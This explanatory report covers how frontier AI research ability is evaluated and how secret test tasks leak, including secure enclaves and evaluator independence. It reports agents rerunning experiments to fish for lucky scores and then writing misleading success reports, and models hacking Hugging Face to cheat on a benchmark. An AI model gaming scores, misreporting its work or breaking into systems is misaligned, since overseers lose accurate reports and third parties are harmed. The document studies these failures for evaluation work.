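The most private tasks come from unpublished research. *METR*, another page of the online guide, describes one such test of Mythos Preview before its release. The task was based on machine-learning research with five key insights, of which Mythos Preview rediscovered four and Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. METR estimated that an experienced research engineer would need several days to a week to come up with, implement and test these insights. Mythos Preview was still poor at judging which ideas were good, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions.

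This is strong evidence of ability because the model can't have remembered the answer. But there were only five insights, and a difference of two on a single project could easily be due to the choice of project. Such tasks are also hard to find, because someone has to do the research and then agree not to publish it while the evaluator is using it.

Epoch AI used a published paper instead. Its InnovationEval tests whether an agent can invent a training method as good as one that human researchers have recently found. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first round, which used a January 2026 paper on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, which had not seen the SDPO paper, each received 3,000 GPU-hours to find a new method for the later stage of training that would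 beat a strong existing one. The agents had no internet access and had to come up with the ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

The score is the share of the paper's improvement that an agent recovers:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{agent's result} - \text{baseline}}{\text{SDPO's result} - \text{baseline}}$$

On a generous reading, Sol recovered 35%. But its method made training much slower, and some of the gain came from tricks outside the scope of the task. When Owen and Bye compared results after similar training time and counted only the legitimate part of the method, the share fell to 15%. Even that part seems to have come from older methods that Sol had already learned. Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

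Both agents nevertheless wrote reports that implied success. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a better score. This is the best-of-many bias from the section on theory, except that here the agent does the selecting. The agents' reasoning shows that both knew the reruns would inflate their results. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's report left them out. Epoch's researchers had to check every submission by hand, which adds to the cost of a test that already uses thousands of dollars of computing per agent.

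The 15% is hard to interpret. It concerns only one paper, and because researchers try many ideas and publish the ones that work, a successful paper sets a much higher standard than a typical attempt. Most human teams given 3,000 GPU-hours and the same instructions might also fall well short of SDPO. A human baseline would settle this, but would require paying several expert teams for weeks or months. Without one, the result is good evidence that these agents could not match a strong published innovation on demand, but weak evidence about how they compare with an ordinary researcher.

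InnovationEval went stale before Epoch finished writing it up. Models released in the meantime could recall details of the SDPO paper, so it was probably in their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by building on a partial version of SDPO. Its report didn't mention SDPO, but the model had searched the starting code for that name, so Owen and Bye attribute most of its score to memory. Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO but abandoned the attempt after several disappointing experiments.

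These later runs offer some evidence on how much knowing the method helps with a long research task, a question the controlled experiments left open. Astra is a stronger model than Sol, so its higher score could reflect memory, ability or both. Epoch's other test separates the two better, because it gave the paper's full text to Fable 5, which had failed without help. No agent matched the paper's result, whether it remembered the method or had the text, so knowing the method was not enough for these models. They still had to make it work. The leak was still enough to put Astra in first place.

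Researchers at Princeton, including Kapoor, used even newer papers. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese article from the publisher of *Nature*, describes their method, which they call shadow evaluation. The team chose two papers submitted in 2026 to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. An AI system received each paper's research question, did its own project and wrote its own paper. The people who wrote the original paper then judged the result.

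The choice of judges was a response to earlier work by Sakana AI, which had submitted three papers written by its AI Scientist to an academic meeting. One received scores high enough for acceptance. Kapoor considers peer review an unreliable measure of quality, especially for AI-written research. People who have just spent months on the same question know it better than an overworked reviewer and have more reason to read carefully.

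The system combined Claude Opus 4.8 with a modified version of the agent software OpenClaw. It could create other agents, run experiments, search the internet and simulate peer review. It had six days and $3,000 of computing for each paper. The goal of one project was to develop a precise way to control a chatbot's personality, and the goal of the other was to develop a fault detector for a type of neural network.

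The system was good at engineering. It ran hundreds of experiments without getting stuck, wrote plausible literature reviews and caught some of its own fabrications. But the original authors gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The system settled on a hypothesis too early and did not revisit it when its method failed. It reviewed its own work too leniently and kept narrowing its conclusions until they meant little. It also left much of its time and computing budget unused, so a larger budget would probably not have helped.

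Some researchers thought that tighter controls on the agent would fix part of this, and Kapoor's team is still improving the system. The judges were also not neutral, because authors may undervalue an approach that differs from their own. With only two papers, one unusual question could change the overall result. But InnovationEval used newer models, a different task and a numerical score, and its agents also struggled more with ideas than with running experiments. Together, the two tests make the general finding more credible than either would alone, at least for models of mid-2026.

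The two tests are open to different kinds of cheating. According to Huxiu, the Princeton system did not exploit loopholes, but both of Epoch's agents tried to get high scores by luck. One likely reason is that Epoch's agents were given a score to raise, while Princeton's system had to satisfy a person. The Princeton system could, however, search the internet. A newly submitted paper is probably too recent to be in a model's training data, but authors often post their papers online immediately, so an agent that can search may still find the answer.

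### Why tasks go stale and what it costs to replace them

A task can lose its value even if nobody leaks it. Regularly replacing tasks, known as rotation, helps with some causes but does little about others.

| Cause | What happens to the score | Does rotation help? |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | The best models all come close to the maximum | Only if the new tasks are harder |
| A passing knowledge cutoff | Models may have read the solution | Yes, until the next cutoff |
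| Similar public tasks | Practice on the same type of task raises the score | Little, unless the type changes too |
| Methods becoming common knowledge | A test of discovery turns into a test of execution | Yes, if the new tasks need newer ideas |

Saturation is the most expensive. If horizons double every *D* months, raising the longest horizon that a suite can measure reliably from *H*₀ to *H*₁ keeps it useful for an additional

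$$L = D\,\log_2\frac{H_1}{H_0}$$

months. At the faster pace of four months per doubling, moving the limit from 16 hours to a working month of 167 hours would buy about 13 and a half months. At seven months per doubling, it would buy almost two years. Human baselines for the new tasks would cost about ten times as much per attempt. Every further doubling of task length would double that cost again and buy only four to seven more months. Recruiting people, timing them for a month and repairing the tasks could use up much of the time gained before the first model takes the test. Estimating human times instead of measuring them saves most of the money, but makes the horizons less certain just where the suite needs them most.

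A knowledge cutoff that has passed a paper's publication date is easier to deal with, because researchers publish new papers all the time. Each paper reports finished research, so the evaluator doesn't need a human baseline to know that a solution exists. But the evaluator still has to find a suitable paper, build a working environment, run the agents and check their claims. Less than nine months after the paper behind the SDPO task came out, Epoch reported on models that remembered it. To test every major release this way, an evaluator would need new papers at least once or twice a year, and several at a time to average out the differences between them.

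Training a model on similar public tasks is a form of targeting, and new private tasks of the same type don't remove the advantage it gives. Even if METR changed the starting script or the constraints of its speedrun every month, a model trained on the public records would still do well. The evaluator has to change the kind of problem, which is more work than writing another variant because a new kind needs its own scoring program and trials with people. The change also protects the suite only until developers start to train on that kind of problem too.

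It is less clear that evaluators should try to keep methods from becoming common knowledge. Human researchers also read papers, and a model that can use SDPO is more useful than one that can't. A rising score is misleading only if readers take it to mean that models can find new methods by themselves. An evaluator that wants to measure discovery can make the published method the new baseline and ask for an improvement on it, as the NanoGPT competition does with each record. The evaluator then no longer knows how large an improvement is possible, so a failure could mean that the agent is weak or that little remains to find.

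Rotation also makes it harder to compare models over time. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, the estimated time horizons of existing models shifted, and METR attributed most of the change to the new tasks and to chance. Replacing every task would have a larger effect. An unusually easy selection helps both models if they attempt the same 31 tasks, but only one of them if they attempt different sets. With different sets of 31 and success rates of about half, the standard error of the difference between the two models' scores is 12.7 percentage points, so even a 20-point improvement could be luck.

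The usual remedy is to keep some old tasks in each new version and to run older models on the new ones. But old tasks have had longer to leak, and running older models takes time and money. When METR measured earlier models again in January, it left out some that had been far behind the best when they came out. Developers also withdraw old models, after which evaluators can no longer test them on new tasks.

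## Engineering trials: keeping tasks secret when the developer runs the model

New tasks are expensive, so an evaluator wants each one to stay secret for as long as possible. This is easy with an open-weight model, which the evaluator can download and run on its own computers. With a closed model, the tasks have to go through the developer's API.

Encryption protects the tasks in transit, but the developer's servers have to decrypt a prompt before the model can answer it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues that an evaluator can't test a closed model through its API without showing the developer the test in plain text.

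Agent tasks reveal more to the developer than single questions. The agent's tools usually run on the evaluator's computers, but at each step the software sends the model the instructions, the contents of files and the output of commands. Even if the evaluator hides the scoring program, the developer can see the model's solution. METR runs each task six times, so the developer's servers receive six attempted solutions. If the agent can measure its own progress, as in the NanoGPT speedrun, the record also shows which ideas worked.

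### How a task can escape

The most direct way for a developer to see an evaluator's tasks is through its stored logs. Since June 2026, Anthropic has by default kept prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, as *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains. Normally no employee can read them. If an automated system flags a conversation as potentially harmful, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a tamper-proof log records that they did. Anthropic may also keep flagged conversations longer. An evaluator's tasks are probably more likely than ordinary traffic to be flagged, because many involve hacking or other dangerous skills.

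The worst outcome is for a task to move from the logs into training data. Anthropic says it has never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission, and OpenAI says it trains on such data only if customers opt in. Outsiders can't check either statement. Trask and colleagues also worry about accidents, which a contract may not prevent.

An agent with web access can leak a task to the internet. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance*, Anthropic's account of a web-search test, describes online shops that turn search queries into permanent pages, even when no product matches. If an agent types part of a test question into such a site, it publishes that text, and a later agent may find the page.

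A capable agent may also break into the system that stores the answers. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model had hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. The models combined at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities, according to Epoch AI. METR's first scan of its own evaluations found no evidence that agents had hacked third parties.

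Evaluators can also leak tasks. A transcript of an agent's run normally includes the task instructions, so publishing it reveals the task. METR publishes some transcripts in an online viewer, and in the spring of 2026 a bug in that viewer made unpublished transcripts accessible too.

### METR's two near-misses

METR (2026) described this bug and an earlier theft in an August security report. In March, one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal cloud server behind a Google login. A flaw in the AI-written app that controlled the agents silently turned off the login, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the server and got an API key by asking one of the agents for it. Over the next three weeks, the attacker used the key to run public models, spending about $600,000 of credits that a developer had given METR.

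METR was slow to notice because its evaluations normally use huge numbers of tokens and produce many spurious error messages. The key also had no spending limit. But the researcher had no access to sensitive data, and METR found no damage beyond the stolen key.

In May, attackers began a longer campaign against METR. They seemed to want money and may have been looking for access to frontier models. They used AI agents to search for weaknesses, tried passwords on METR's login services and sent staff phishing messages.

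Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a way to query the database behind its transcript viewer. The queries returned only public data by default, but a bug made it possible to read unpublished results. Some of these came from sensitive models, and METR had put them in the database by mistake. After a tip about the attackers, METR took the service down, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent security researcher later found and reported the bug. The attackers had tried the service in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug or read any private data.

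METR has since separated its public services from its internal systems and hired a head of security. Its report offers more reassurance about developers' secrets than about the tasks. METR sorts its data into four categories, mainly by how sensitive the model or the developer's information is. Transcripts from public models are in the second-lowest category, where METR keeps restrictions light so that researchers can work easily. A transcript of a public model attempting a private task would seem to belong there. If that transcript leaked, the task would no longer be private, even though the developer would lose little. METR does not say whether the exposed database contained private tasks.

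### What zero data retention covers

Zero data retention is the usual defence against leaks through the developer's logs. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that, for eligible customers, the company does not keep prompts or the model's responses after processing a request, and its staff can't review them. The one exception is for images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI has to report by law. The promise concerns storage, so the servers still handle each task in plain text and automated safety systems still examine it.

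An evaluator can verify very little of this. It can read the contract and check its account settings, but it can't see whether the developer has deleted anything. It could hold back some finished tasks to detect leaks later, as Zhang and colleagues did with GSM1k, but this works badly for a small suite. If METR sent the developer half of its original 32 fully private tasks and held back the rest, the difference between the scores on the two halves would have a standard error of about 18 percentage points at a 50% success rate. A leak would have to raise the score by about 35 points to be distinguishable from chance, and by then the tasks would already be compromised.

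A promise to keep the tasks secret is easier to trust when it comes from an outside host of open-weight models, as METR requires for its private tasks, because a host that doesn't train models has little use for them. An evaluator with enough chips can also run the model itself, so it doesn't have to rely on a promise.

The developer of a closed model decides whether to offer zero data retention. Anthropic withdrew it for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 because some attacks are visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that tests models on abstract reasoning puzzles, refused to submit its private questions under the new rule and did not run its verified tests on Fable 5, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

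By September Anthropic had found a compromise. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which customers can keep the logs in their own cloud storage. Anthropic's software searches the logs for signs of misuse and sends any warnings to the customer. OpenAI had previewed a similar system in August.

Until Anthropic's system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable models with zero data retention. ARC Prize requires zero data retention from every company it tests, and its *Results* page lists scores for Fable 5.2 dated 9 November, so the two organisations have presumably reached an agreement.

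This option is a fragile basis for a test that has to stay secret for years. Anthropic's *Covered Models* page describes it as temporary and limits it to customers' internal business applications, and Anthropic reserves the right to withdraw it. The page names only the Fable models, so an evaluator that wants the same terms for the more restricted Mythos models would need a separate agreement.

The developer's and evaluator's interests conflict. A developer that stores nothing can miss an attack spread over many requests, and an evaluator that tests for dangerous abilities sends requests that look like such an attack.

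### A design that assumes some leakage

ARC Prize accepts that its tasks may leak and limits the damage by dividing them into groups. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives the numbers for the second version of its test, ARC-AGI-2:

| Set | Tasks | Who receives the tasks | What they measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training | 400 | Anyone | Nothing official; developers use them for practice |
| Semi-private | 120 | Companies whose models ARC Prize tests | Commercial models, and interim competition scores |
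| Private | 120 | A few trusted parties | Final competition scores |

Systems that attempt ARC Prize's private set, which holds its most secure tasks, have no internet access. ARC Prize therefore can't use the set to test models that run behind an API, including the most capable ones.

ARC Prize relies on zero data retention and a new version of the test about once a year to protect its semi-private set. It turns off web search during tests because a search could leak a task. It also limits how many models it tests and tells developers not to expect repeated rounds of feedback.

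ARC Prize checks for leaks by comparing scores on the public and semi-private tasks. Developers can train on the public tasks, so if the gap between the two scores narrows over time, the semi-private tasks may have leaked. But the gap also narrows when models become good enough to solve nearly everything. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, the newest version, so it could not score any higher on the public tasks.

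Whether a leak widens or narrows the gap also depends on which set is harder. On ARC-AGI-3 the public tasks are harder, so a leak of semi-private tasks would widen the gap. The check is therefore useful only while models still fail many tasks and the evaluator knows how the two sets differ in difficulty.

Evaluators of AI research ability could copy the division into sets by treating every task they have sent to an API as semi-private and keeping a reserve for open-weight models. Replacing tasks every year would be harder to copy, because a research task takes far more work to write than a puzzle.

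### Why both sides need privacy

Most work on access for outside evaluators has focused on protecting the developer. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators need protection too, and that without it readers can't fully trust an evaluation's independence or results.

They define the problem with sets. Let *P* be the information that one side wants to keep from the other, and *R* the information that it requires from the other. With *M* for the model's owner and *E* for the evaluator, a mutual privacy problem exists when

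$$P_M \cap R_E \neq \emptyset \quad\text{and}\quad P_E \cap R_M \neq \emptyset$$

The evaluator wants to keep its questions private and the developer wants to keep its model private, but in an ordinary API test the evaluator has to send the questions to the developer's servers, where the model answers them.

Developers have good reasons to keep details of their models secret. The weights of a leading model already cost tens of millions of dollars to train when Bucknall and colleagues wrote, and details of its design or training could help competitors. Information about its safeguards could help people get around them. Evaluators want to hide their tasks to keep them out of training data, and sometimes because the tasks contain dangerous information. They may also want to hide how they score answers, so that developers don't build models to suit the scoring.

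The evaluator often needs more than the model's answers, and may want to examine its internal workings, test a version without safeguards or confirm that the version it tested is the one the public will use. Without that confirmation, a developer could submit one version for testing and sell another. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identification number, which would reveal nothing about its design.

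The argument is convincing for tasks that an evaluator wants to reuse, but secrecy also prevents the developer from pointing out broken tasks, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified.

The developer could give the evaluator the model's weights, but Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's weights in readable form to protect a benchmark. Evaluators could also work inside the company, or the two sides could put the model and the test on a computer that neither can look into.

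### How a secure enclave hides the model and the test

A secure enclave is a processor that encrypts its memory and proves which software it runs, so that its operator cannot read the data inside. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to derive a private key. The manufacturer also publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time the enclave starts, the chip creates a separate key to encrypt the enclave's memory, and it destroys that key when the enclave stops.

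Encrypted memory would not protect the tasks if the software inside copied them and sent them to the developer. Both sides therefore need to check exactly what is running, which they do through a process called attestation. As the computer starts, each layer of software calculates a hash of the next layer, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software, before running it. The chip signs the complete list of hashes, along with a new public key that ties the encrypted connection to this particular enclave.

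A hash identifies the program that is running but doesn't show what it does. Reproducible software solves this problem because anyone who builds it from the public source code gets an identical file, and therefore the same hash. A single honest person who rebuilds the software and finds a different hash can expose a substitution. Before sending any data, each side checks the chip's signature and compares the hashes with the ones it expects. Each side also supplies a random number that the signed report must include, so that nobody can reuse an old report.

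The lowest layers, such as the code inside the processor, are closed, so users have to trust the chip maker. But these layers are the same for every customer, which makes it difficult for a cloud provider to use them against one evaluator.

Each side may also want to hide some of its own code. Trask and colleagues allow both sides to black out parts of their code, as long as the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. These functions do local calculations, such as adding arrays of numbers, and can't send anything over a network.

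The full procedure has seven steps:

1. The developer prepares the model's weights and the code that runs it. The evaluator prepares the test and its own code.
2. One side rents the enclave and starts it. Its only special power is to switch the enclave off.
3. Each side requests the signed hashes and checks them.
4. If necessary, each side provides a fake version of its model or test, so that the other can write compatible code.
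5. Both sides upload their real material through encrypted connections.
6. Each side reviews the other's code, including a check that the hidden parts use only approved functions, and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to whoever the two sides have agreed should receive it.

In the basic design the evaluator gets only summary scores, and the enclave then shuts down.

### The pilots with GPT-2 and Gemini

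In 2024 Anthropic, the UK AI Safety Institute and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tried an early version. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that they ran GPT-2 on five rows of a biology dataset. Preparing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Transferring the material, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, or about 4%.

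The pilot used a public model and a public dataset in place of confidential ones, so it tested the procedure without putting any secrets at risk. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that this left the main goal unmet.

In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced that Google DeepMind and its partners had tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small closed model, in an enclave on Google's cloud. One test used reserve prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons. No model had processed these prompts before, and they covered topics such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, decrypted the model's answers and judged them itself, so here the evaluator received more than summary scores. Singapore's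 AI Safety Institute ran the other test with its own private prompts about harmful content.

The tests showed that a leading developer and outside evaluators could agree to use real secrets in this way. They were weaker evidence that Google could not have read the prompts, because the setup fell short of the design in three respects. Some of Gemini's code was proprietary and too difficult to replace, so AVERI went ahead knowing that it could not inspect all the code or confirm that it used only approved functions. Outsiders could not reproduce the exact build of the enclave's operating system. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report.

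An enclave is supposed to be safe unless the cloud provider and the chip maker work together against the user. In this pilot, the cloud provider was also the developer AVERI wanted to hide the prompts from. An independent cloud and an independent verification service would make the arrangement much more convincing. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google or OpenMined, list all three shortcomings and plan to revisit them.

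They also put the computing overhead at less than 5%, but they took that figure from a 2023 NVIDIA article about its H100 chips and did not measure it in the pilot.

### From short prompts to research tasks

The pilots used short prompts and models that fit on one chip. An AI research task would need a much larger model, tools and many hours of computing, each of which makes an enclave harder to use.

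The Gemini pilot used a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would need at least 13 such chips just to hold its weights. The chips would have to exchange encrypted data constantly. According to the 2024 pilot's report, the timing of these exchanges could reveal details of the model. Trask and colleagues name a larger cluster of enclaves as their next step.

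The extra computing may be manageable. If the 5% figure also held for a cluster, one of Epoch AI's 3,000 GPU-hour experiments would need at most 150 more GPU-hours. But at the pace of the 2024 pilot, approving 228 tasks one by one would take about 102 hours with everyone on a call. The two sides could save most of that time by approving one general program that runs every task, but they would then have to trust it with tasks that the developer hasn't seen.

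Tools are a more basic problem. In the procedure above, both sides approve all the code before it runs, but a research agent writes new code as it works. It may also need to install software, and for a task like the NanoGPT speedrun it needs several servers to train models. If all this happened inside the enclave, the approved program would have to isolate the agent's code so that it couldn't reach the weights or send data out.

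The evaluator could instead keep the agent's tools on its own computers and put only the model in the enclave. Prompts would travel to the enclave encrypted, and replies would come back the same way. This is close to how evaluators use APIs today, and it would hide the tasks from the developer without requiring anyone to approve the agent's code in advance. But the enclave would need an open connection for the whole run, and the developer would want assurance that nobody could use that connection to extract the weights. The pilots didn't test this arrangement.

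The evaluator would also need to see much more than a final score. METR checks transcripts for cheating and technical faults, and in evaluating GPT-5 it also used the model's reasoning, which developers often keep hidden. The developer and the evaluator would first have to agree on who sees that reasoning, and an enclave can then enforce the agreement.

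## Institutional cases: trusting the evaluator and checking its results from outside

An enclave can hide a test from the developer, but people who read the score still can't see the tasks. They have to trust that the evaluator wrote sound tasks, scored them correctly and reported results the developer might dislike. How much they have to trust the evaluator depends on who paid for the test, who has seen it, who can edit the report and how much data the evaluator publishes.

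### FrontierMath and its sponsor

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred original mathematics problems, most of them unpublished. Epoch AI introduced it in November 2024, when the best models solved less than 2% of it. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%. Epoch did not disclose until then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this, and in January 2025 a post on LessWrong complained about it. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied that the contract had barred Epoch from naming its sponsor until around the launch of o3, and conceded that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, but had verbally agreed not to train on them. Later that month, Epoch said that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned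 them, and that OpenAI would receive the problems but not the solutions for a holdout set of 50.

The holdout is a useful check, because a model that had memorised solutions would do worse on the 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI never received. But it can only detect a large effect. If a model would solve 25% of both groups unaided, the standard error of the difference between them is √(0.25 × 0.75 × (1/50 + 1/250)), or 6.7 percentage points. Memorisation would have to add about 13 points to stand out from chance. The holdout also can't detect targeting. OpenAI, unlike its competitors, could use the other 250 problems to find out which training methods work, which might raise its scores on both groups.

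When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. This result is not evidence of cheating in December, because the released model differed from the one tested then, OpenAI had probably used more computing per problem, and the two tests used different versions of the problem set. Epoch again combined disclosure with a holdout for the harder problems it added later in 2025.

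Nobody has shown that OpenAI misused the problems. The dispute arose because Epoch had agreed not to disclose its sponsor, in addition to keeping the test private.

### Who can change METR's reports

METR doesn't let developers pay for its assessments. It runs on donations, but AI companies give it access to their models and free tokens. These gifts can be large. The stolen credits, for example, were worth $600,000. Without such gifts, METR would have to pay to test public models and couldn't test unreleased ones at all.

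Developers can influence reports more directly through their rights over the text, which have varied from report to report. After METR published its evaluation of GPT-5 in 2025, Lucas Sato of METR wrote that it had left out details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Sato wrote that none of these omissions affected METR's conclusions.

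The terms were stricter for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. A developer with that right could block an unfavourable report.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with several companies, gave the developers less control. METR sent them a draft a week before publication, explicitly as notice rather than for approval, and made only minor edits in response. The companies could still ask for redactions. METR told readers about the redactions it considered relevant to its conclusions, but acknowledged that this was a subjective judgement and that some interesting supporting details had been removed without a note. METR also wrote that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that this had influenced the pilot's design, for example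 by giving companies the option of a silent exit.

The terms have not steadily loosened since then. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary on Mythos 5.2 before METR signed off on it (see the first section).

METR has nevertheless published conclusions that a developer would not have chosen. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR thought the survey was weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because METR's earlier research had shown that it is hard to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

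This is better evidence of independence than any policy on conflicts of interest, but it doesn't help readers check the underlying tests. According to an updated version of the review, Anthropic's report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including its internal suites of AI research tasks. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. It had gone further in March, when it read the unredacted text of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 and judged the redactions against four criteria (METR, 2026).

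### Evaluators inside the company

In autumn 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI announced that outside evaluators would work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. Anthropic therefore shows this information to evaluators, who publish their evidence and conclusions. It wants evaluators who have expertise in testing frontier models and hold no equity in the company.

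EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) and Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) describe METR's terms. OpenAI describes its own arrangements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR employees | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
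| Access | Similar to an employee's, with company equipment, a workspace and internal tools | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Publication | METR publishes its results, and Anthropic has no veto | Each organisation publishes independently |
| Developer's rights | Can require redactions of some sensitive findings | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, on narrower terms. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so similar conclusions from it about the two companies would be weaker evidence than agreement between two separate evaluators. OpenAI uses four organisations, which could allow such a comparison, but only if at least two of them examine the same question.

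The right to redact can matter almost as much as a veto. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out three weeks after Anthropic's announcement and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks, conducted about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

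Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the redacted details could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

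Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, which is more than they usually learn about a confidential evaluation, but they can't judge whether the missing evidence supports the conclusion. METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it, so another evaluator might well read it differently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, infers that the published argument is only the part METR was allowed to make and that the full case is stronger. That may be true, but readers can't verify it, which is why Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full report.

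Access showed that Anthropic's public account of its own progress was less informative than its private one. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version put the acceleration of research at less than a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 for one leading indicator from the private figures and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

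In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) had argued in September that this kind of arrangement can't work. He was responding to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

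The objection about authority is convincing, because Anthropic could end METR's access at any time, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator. Still, the reports METR published in May and November show that it provides some check. But those are only the reports that reached the public. An evaluator that depends on the company for access might soften its criticism before anyone outside sees a draft, and outsiders would have no way of knowing.

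According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. METR's staff can interview researchers at Anthropic, but they can't repeat those interviews at the company as it was last year. A private task suite is easier to repeat, because METR can give the same tasks to models from several developers and over several years.

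### Tests held by governments

A government body can keep tests secret without depending on a developer's goodwill or money. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has done this for facial recognition for many years. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues describe how NIST's 2006 Face Recognition Vendor Test ran every company's algorithm on the same hidden images in the same computing environment. NIST often keeps its images secret even after an evaluation ends, but publishes detailed results.

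Truong and colleagues rate public trust in NIST's test as high and trust in Scale AI's private leaderboards as only moderate, because Scale is a company with commercial interests. These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not survey results, but the reasoning is sound because NIST has no facial recognition product to sell and doesn't need the vendors as customers.

The facial recognition test is easier to keep secret than a test of a frontier language model because the vendors' software runs in NIST's environment. A government evaluator that sends prompts to a developer's API has the same leakage problem as METR. Singapore's AI Safety Institute avoided part of that problem by running its own private prompts on Gemini inside an enclave. A government also needs staff who can write good research tasks, and the companies being tested want to hire the same people.

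Public ownership doesn't make a secret test easier to check. If NIST used mislabelled images, outsiders could detect the error only by noticing something odd in the results.

### What outsiders can recalculate

METR publishes its analysis code and raw data, so outsiders can redo everything that happens after a model has finished a task. For each run, the data list the model, the task, the estimated time a human would need for it, and whether the model passed. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) counts 41,629 runs on 170 tasks in METR's first release and 24,008 runs on 228 tasks in the second. The releases share 155 tasks and 1,707 runs, so getting the same result from both would not be an independent replication.

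The most thorough reanalysis is the one from October by Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley. They dropped METR's straight-line assumption about human time and difficulty, and estimated the relationship from the data:

$$\log\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)} = \alpha_j - \beta\,f(\log_2 t)$$

Here *p*ⱼ(*t*) is the probability that AI *j* succeeds on a task that takes people time *t*, and αⱼ is that AI's ability. The function *f* converts human time into difficulty. It can be curved, but it never decreases as tasks get longer. The slope *β* is the same for every AI. METR's usual method replaces *f* with a straight line and gives each AI its own slope.

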